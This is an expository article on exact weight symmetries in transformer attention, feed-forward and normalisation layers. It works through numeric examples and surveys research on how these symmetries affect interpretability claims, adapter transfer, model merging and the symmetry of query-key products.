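An attention head multiplies a token's residual vector x by three matrices to get a query xW_Q, a key xW_K and a value xW_V. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is the attention score. The head divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in a query, and softmax turns a token's scaled scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O and adds the product to the residual stream.

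Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products. One may therefore multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix G, provided one multiplies W_K by the transposed inverse of G:

(W_Q G)(W_K (G⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q G G⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

In a two-dimensional example, let two tokens have residual vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that their queries and keys are the rows of W_Q and W_K. The change adds the first entry of each query to its second entry, and subtracts the second entry of each key from its first.

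| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Query of token 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Query of token 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Key of token 1 | (1, 3) | (−2, 3) |
| Key of token 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Scores of token 2 for tokens 1 and 2 | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 |

Before the change, token 2's score for token 1 is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, and afterwards it is 2 × (−2) + 3 × 3 = 5. Token 2's attention weights also stay the same, at 0.67 on token 1 and 0.33 on itself. But the first key entry is positive for both tokens before the change and has opposite signs afterwards. That entry could therefore be interpreted as a feature the tokens share or as one that distinguishes them, depending only on which of the equivalent sets of weights the model happens to have.

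As with the attention layer that Shahverdi and colleagues trained, one can also reorder whole heads, or apply an invertible map to a head's values and undo it in W_O, which leaves the product W_V W_O unchanged. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that a head can also be split in two. The layer's output stays the same if both halves keep the original attention pattern and their value-output products add up to the original one.

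If the keys have a bias, adding any vector to it leaves the output unchanged. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, list this among the symmetries that reordering does not cover. Adding (1, 0) to both keys in the example raises token 2's scores from 5 and 4 to 7 and 6. Softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is still 1, so the attention weights do not change.

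Many recent language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which reduces these freedoms. RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are. Suppose this rotates the key of token 1 by 90 degrees relative to the query of token 2. With the original weights, the key becomes (−3, 1) and the score is −5. With the altered weights, the key becomes (−3, −2) and the score is −12, so the change is no longer a symmetry.

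*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) describes the changes to queries and keys that rotary encoding still allows. Within each pair of coordinates, queries and keys can be rotated by the same angle and scaled by reciprocal factors. This gives two free numbers per pair, so a head with 64-dimensional queries has 64 free numbers instead of 64² = 4,096. Some models also share one set of keys among a group of heads, so any change to those keys must be compatible with the queries of every head in the group. For such a layer with rotary encoding, *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts GD free query-key numbers, where G is the number of groups and D is the length of a query, compared with HD² for H ordinary heads. With 32 heads, 8 groups and D = 128, that is 1,024 free numbers instead of 524,288. The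 freedom between values and outputs does not depend on the position encoding.

These calculations show that certain weight changes leave the output unchanged, but they don't rule out others. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) addresses whether others exist by examining when two multi-head attention layers compute the same function. Its main theorem amounts to saying that attention heads are linearly independent, and it covers rotary encoding as a special case.

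### Feed-forward neurons and their signs

A feed-forward layer in GPT-2 is an ordinary hidden layer with GELU, so one may reorder its neurons but not rescale them or flip their signs. Llama and many later models use a gated design called SwiGLU, for which *GaugeQuant* (2026) gives the formula

output = [SiLU(xW_gate) ⊙ (xW_up)] W_down.

SiLU(z), a smooth function similar to ReLU, is z times the sigmoid of z, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, a gate and an "up" sum, and its activation is SiLU(gate) × up.

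The up total does not pass through an activation function, so a neuron's up weights can be scaled without changing its gate weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that multiplying the up weights by a factor c and the outgoing weights by 1/c leaves the output the same. When c = −1, both sets of weights change sign. Suppose a neuron has a gate total of 2, which the activation function turns into 1.76, an up total of 3 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. Its activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28, and it contributes 5.28 × 0.5 = 2.64. After the sign change, its activation is −5.28 and its outgoing weight is −0.5, so it still contributes 2.64.

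Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the texts on which its activation is highest. For a SwiGLU neuron, the sign flip swaps these texts with those on which its activation is lowest, so an interpretation should cover both sets. Flipping the gate's sign instead would change the function, because SiLU(2) is 1.76 but SiLU(−2) is −0.24.

### The residual stream

All layers read from and write to the same residual stream, so any change to its coordinates has to be the same everywhere. Kozyra and Bronstein count 301 sets of coordinates in GPT-2 small that can be reordered independently: 288 inside the attention heads (two for each of 144 heads), 12 in the feed-forward layers, and only one for the entire residual stream.

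If the layers only read and wrote by multiplying with matrices, any invertible change of coordinates would do, since each layer could undo it when reading and apply it when writing. The restriction comes from normalisation, which rescales the residual vector before a layer reads it. RMSNorm, used in Llama and Qwen models, divides a vector h of length d by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a trained number called a gain:

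RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ hᵢ / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d).

RMSNorm divides a vector h by its root mean square, then multiplies each entry by a gain. (The actual formula also adds a tiny constant under the root.) For h = (1, 7) and gains of 1 and 2, the root mean square is 5 and the result is (0.2, 2.8). Flipping the sign of the second entry of h gives (0.2, −2.8), so flipping a sign before normalisation has the same effect as flipping it afterwards. Swapping the entries of h also swaps the entries of the result, provided the gains are swapped too. RMSNorm therefore allows signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and independently flip any of their signs.

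A general rotation fails because of the gains. Rotating (1, 7) by about 53 degrees gives (−5, 5), which RMSNorm divides by 5 to get (−1, 1). The same rotation takes the original output (0.2, 2.8) to (−2.12, 1.84), so the new gains would have to be 2.12 and 1.84. But for h = (7, 1) they would have to be about 0.76 and 1.10, so no fixed gains work for both vectors.

LayerNorm, used in GPT-2, subtracts the average of the entries before dividing. The vector (1, 2, 6) has an average of 3, which leaves (−2, −1, 3). Flipping only the first sign changes the average to 2.33 and leaves about (−3.33, −0.33, 3.67), so the other entries change too. Flipping every sign changes the average to −3 and leaves (2, 1, −3), the exact negative of the original result. LayerNorm therefore allows reordering the entries and flipping all their signs together. Flipping all the signs also requires flipping the signs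 of the constants that LayerNorm adds at the end.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that these are the only rotations and reflections that work while the gains stay in place. For RMSNorm, the proof requires that no two coordinates have the same gain in every normalisation layer. In five public models, up to 345 coordinates in a single layer shared a gain with another coordinate, but no two coordinates had the same gain in every layer. Sweeney also applied random permitted changes to seven models, and no token score or other final output moved by more than about 0.0001. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which has LayerNorm, moved the scores by as much as 106.

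One can absorb each gain into the weights that multiply the normalised vector, because multiplying the entries by γ and then by a matrix W is the same as multiplying by one matrix that includes γ. With all gains equal to 1, the vector (1, 7) becomes (0.2, 1.4), and the turn takes this to (−1, 1). Turning first and normalising afterwards gives the same result. Any rotation or reflection of the residual stream is now a symmetry, because they all preserve a vector's length. For LayerNorm, Theus and colleagues also move the subtraction of the average into the weights that write to the stream, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

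Absorbing the gains doesn't change the function, but it removes the only thing in the function that distinguished one set of residual axes from another. Training still depends on the choice of axes. AdamW, a common training method, stores a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and Sweeney shows that signed permutations are the only rotations and reflections that preserve such a list of separate averages. Residual coordinates in a trained model may therefore have some meaning that can't be determined from its function alone.

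### The case for reading neurons

Inside an attention head, nothing singles out the coordinates of a query (except the pairs, with rotary encoding). In a hidden layer with an activation function, the neurons are singled out. Godfrey and colleagues made this argument precise with the intertwiner group of an activation function σ. It contains every invertible matrix A for which there is an invertible matrix B with

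σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for all x.

Here x is the list of the neurons' totals, and the next layer can undo B.

A 45-degree rotation shows why ReLU doesn't allow coordinates to be mixed. ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, 0) into (1, 0). If we rotate first, they become (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which ReLU leaves unchanged. B would have to send (1, 0) to both of these vectors, so no such B exists. For ReLU, the group contains only reorderings combined with positive rescaling. A sigmoid allows only reordering. Squaring allows reordering and any nonzero rescaling, with B multiplying by the square of the factor.

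Godfrey's group proved that if every one of these symmetries maps a finite list of special directions in a ReLU layer onto itself, then each direction in the list lies along the axis of a single neuron. The direction (1, 1), for example, cannot be in the list, because rescaling the first neuron turns it into (2, 1), (3, 1) and so on, and a finite list cannot contain them all.

The group's rotation experiments fit this argument because they favoured neurons only in layers with ReLU. In ConvNeXt, a newer design with no activation function at the point of measurement, rotation increased the number of units that matched a labelled concept. However, ConvNeXt and a ResNet-50 with its ReLU removed had far fewer such units before rotation.

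A stitching experiment tested how closely neurons in different networks correspond. The researchers joined the early layers of one small convolutional classifier to the later layers of another, trained from a different random start, and trained only a connecting layer between them. When that layer could apply any linear map plus a constant, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals, which averaged 91.3 per cent. When it could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer. Low-rank maps did significantly worse despite having more trainable parameters, so reordering and rescaling symmetries account for much of the difference between the two networks.

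Reordering and rescaling neurons does not account for all of the difference between the two networks. It should have been enough if each network had one neuron per feature and both had learned the same features. Godfrey and colleagues consider the remaining gap consistent with features spread over several neurons. InceptionV1 also distributes a car feature over its dog detectors, and Gorton recovered curve features from mixtures of neurons. This evidence is compatible with the theorem, which shows that a ReLU layer has preferred axes but not that features lie along them. That depends on training. Examining single neurons is a reasonable way to start interpreting such a layer, but it is not enough if the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly have nothing in common.

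### Claims that depend on coordinates

Within one saved model, "neuron 409" always refers to the same neuron, so removing it is a well-defined experiment. The symmetries matter when someone compares that neuron with one in another model, or treats its number, sign or size as a finding.

| Object of the claim | Does it survive? | What a comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Yes | Only matching heads, if comparing models |
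| Product W_Q W_Kᵀ or W_V W_O | Yes, for fixed residual coordinates | The same residual coordinates in both models |
| Entry of a query, key or value | No | The products instead |
| Number of a head or neuron | No | Matching by behaviour or weights |
| Sign of a SwiGLU activation | No | A rule for choosing the sign |
| Single residual coordinate | No | Matching of positions and, with RMSNorm, signs |
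| Size of the query weights or their gradient | No | A fixed scale for each head |

The table qualifies the products because their rows and columns refer to residual coordinates. Reordering the residual coordinates reorders the entries of W_Q W_Kᵀ, and rotating them mixes the entries. With rotary encoding, W_Q W_Kᵀ describes the scores only for tokens at distance zero. Each other distance has its own product, with a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ.

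Gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, are easy to misread because they can change even when the output doesn't. Doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights leaves the output the same, but it halves the gradient of the query weights and doubles that of the key weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* warns that such a change can alter rankings of heads by gradient size. Multiplying each weight by its gradient removes the problem for simple rescaling because the scaling factors cancel.

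Sweeney proposes auditing an interpretability result by applying an exact symmetry to the model, confirming that the model's behaviour is unchanged, and checking which named coordinates still appear in the result. He tested an attribution method that ranks residual coordinates by activation times gradient. Reordering the coordinates in four language models changed all ten of the highest-ranked indices, and mapping the new indices back to the original order recovered all ten. He needed only reordering for this method, because a sign flip reverses both the activation and its gradient, leaving their product unchanged.

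### Carrying coordinates from one model to another

Most of Sweeney's experiments concern objects that people move between models, such as steering vectors (vectors added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour) and adapters (small trained updates to the weights). In the clearest test, he took an adapter that teaches Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify the sentiment of sentences, relabelled the base model with a random signed permutation, and transferred the adapter to the relabelled model in different ways.

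| Model and transfer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model with adapter | 0.945 |
| Relabelled model without adapter | 0.525 |
| Adapter copied unchanged | 0.622 |
| Adapter reordered, signs ignored | 0.523 |
| Adapter reordered with signs | 0.944 |

Correcting the order but not the signs was worse than correcting neither, and it eliminated the adapter's entire benefit. When the signs are random, about half of the adapter's input coordinates still have the wrong sign after the order is corrected.

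Sweeney knew the correct relabelling in this test. To recover an unknown one, researchers usually match coordinates by the correlation of their activations, much as Bökman and Kahl matched mirrored filters. This fails for flipped coordinates because a flipped coordinate has a correlation of −1 with its true partner, which therefore ranks last among the candidates. In relabelled models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the usual method found just under 50 per cent of the pairs. Matching by the absolute value of the correlation, then using the sign to identify flips, found all of them.

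Models that companies train separately are not exact relabellings of each other, so Sweeney also compared published models. Fine-tuned versions of the same base model kept between 96.2 and 100 per cent of their coordinates in the same positions, with the same signs. For these models, it was usually best to leave the coordinates unchanged. The inherited positions can also be used to identify a model's parent. All the coordinates of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched the same positions in its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 0.2 per cent for the older Qwen2-1.5B.

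Few coordinates matched between models from separate pretraining runs. For Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, only 28 of 896 coordinates kept the same partner and sign across three kinds of text. Ten of these 28 pairs had opposite signs. Sweeney pushed each of the ten coordinates far from its usual value in one model, did the same to its partner in the other, and compared the effects on the token scores. The effects had a correlation of 0.185 when he accounted for the sign and −0.010 when he ignored it. The signs therefore seem to be real, although the match is weak even with the correct sign. The proportion of negative signs alone is not evidence of this, because shuffling the data to remove any correspondence also gave about 50 per cent.

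### Rotating one transformer to match another

Separately trained transformers match better when their residual coordinates are allowed to mix. For the larger pair, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, Sweeney measured how well one model's activations predict the other's on new text. Fitted reorderings of the coordinates, with or without sign flips, gave an R² of about −0.7, which is worse than always predicting the average. A rotation gave 0.15, and an unrestricted linear map gave 0.47.

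Theus and colleagues used rotations to merge whole transformers. Their measure resembles the barrier that Bökman and Kahl used for mirrored networks, but is based on loss instead of accuracy. They mix the weights of two trained models in different proportions and record the largest amount by which the mixed model's loss exceeds the average of the two models' losses, weighted in the same proportions. Before mixing, they replace the second model with a copy that gives the same outputs, which they make by absorbing the normalisation gains, reordering the heads and the feed-forward neurons, and applying one rotation or reflection to the residual stream.

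| Method of alignment | Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformers, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The methods in the last two rows differ only in the symmetry they allow for the residual stream, so the comparison is good evidence that permutations alone are not enough for transformers. Weight matching already found nearly the same order of heads and neurons as the learned method. Most of the later improvement came from refining the rotation.

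The learned method trains the rotation to lower the loss of the mixture. A rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable numbers, while a permutation has none that vary continuously, so part of the gain may come from this freedom to fit. But every candidate computes exactly the same function as the original second model, so a barrier of zero shows that some equivalent copy of that model mixes smoothly with the first, though not that a direction with a known meaning in one model has the same meaning in the other. The models were also small, with six layers each.

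Sweeney aligned two RMSNorm models of about 10 million parameters, trained on the same text from different random starts. The barrier between them was 1.68 without alignment, 0.66 with permutation alone, and 0.42 with permutation and sign flips.

Some questions do not require aligning coordinates. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models solve a task in the same way by measuring how well a linear map turns the activations of one into those of the other. They first make variants of each model by altering parts that do not matter for the task, then check whether a variant is closer to its own original than to the other model. A score of 1 means that the measure does not distinguish the two models. On sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary", scores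 averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier circuit studies had found the same division between the families.

However, this method ignores every linear change of coordinates, including some that are not symmetries of the layer. It could therefore rate two ReLU layers as alike because they hold the same information in different mixtures of neurons, even though ReLU acts differently on those mixtures.

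### A symmetry inside the query-key product

The product W_Q W_Kᵀ can reveal a learned symmetry that is hard to see in W_Q and W_K separately. If the product equals its transpose, any two tokens give each other the same score before softmax. This happens, for instance, when W_Q and W_K are identical. An invertible change of basis usually makes the two matrices differ but leaves their product unchanged, so the symmetry is still visible in the product.

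Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, split M into a symmetric part M_s = (M + Mᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part M_n = (M − Mᵀ)/2, and defined the symmetry score

s = 2(‖M_s‖² − ‖M_n‖²)/‖M‖²,

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 2 for a symmetric matrix, −2 for an antisymmetric one, and close to 0 for a large random one. In the two-token example, M has the rows (3, 0) and (5, 4). Its symmetric part has a squared size of 37.5 and its antisymmetric part 12.5, which gives a score of 2 × 25/50 = 1. Token 2 gives token 1 a score of 5 but receives 0 in return, and this difference is the antisymmetric part.

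Their theory predicts that the score depends on a model's training objective. When token j helps predict token i, training adds a multiple of the matrix xᵢxⱼᵀ to M, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the tokens' residual vectors written as columns. An encoder such as BERT learns to fill in missing tokens from the text on both sides. Each token in a pair can help predict the other, so training adds multiples of both xᵢxⱼᵀ and xⱼxᵢᵀ. If the two coefficients are about equal, the sum is nearly symmetric. A decoder such as GPT predicts each token only from earlier ones, so training adds a multiple of just one of the two matrices. Saponati and colleagues prove that this tends to concentrate M's weight in a few large columns.

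Across published models, including BERT, ModernBERT, GPT, Llama 3, Phi and Mistral, encoders had clearly more symmetric products than decoders, and decoders had more dominant columns. Vision and audio models showed the same difference. Published models also differ in size, data and design, so the researchers trained 12-layer transformers as encoders and as decoders on the same text. The symmetry score started at zero and rose higher in the encoders on all three data sets, and later layers became more symmetric than early ones. This comparison is the stronger evidence that the training objective causes the difference. Encoders that started with symmetric products also learned faster and reached higher accuracy on language tasks, which suggests that the symmetry is useful.

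Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the symmetry score, because it rotates M and Mᵀ in the same way. But rotation can remove dominant columns, which signed permutations preserve. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with all its weight in one column can have two equally large columns after a 45-degree rotation. Absorbing the normalisation gains, unlike rotating, does change the symmetry score unless M is exactly symmetric or antisymmetric, so a comparison between models has to treat the gains consistently.

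If M covers all the heads in a layer, it is the sum of their separate products. Two heads with products A and Aᵀ would then give a perfectly symmetric sum, even if neither product is symmetric. To find out whether encoders learn symmetric heads or pairs of heads whose products are transposes of each other, one could compute the score for each head and compare each head's product with the transposes of the others.
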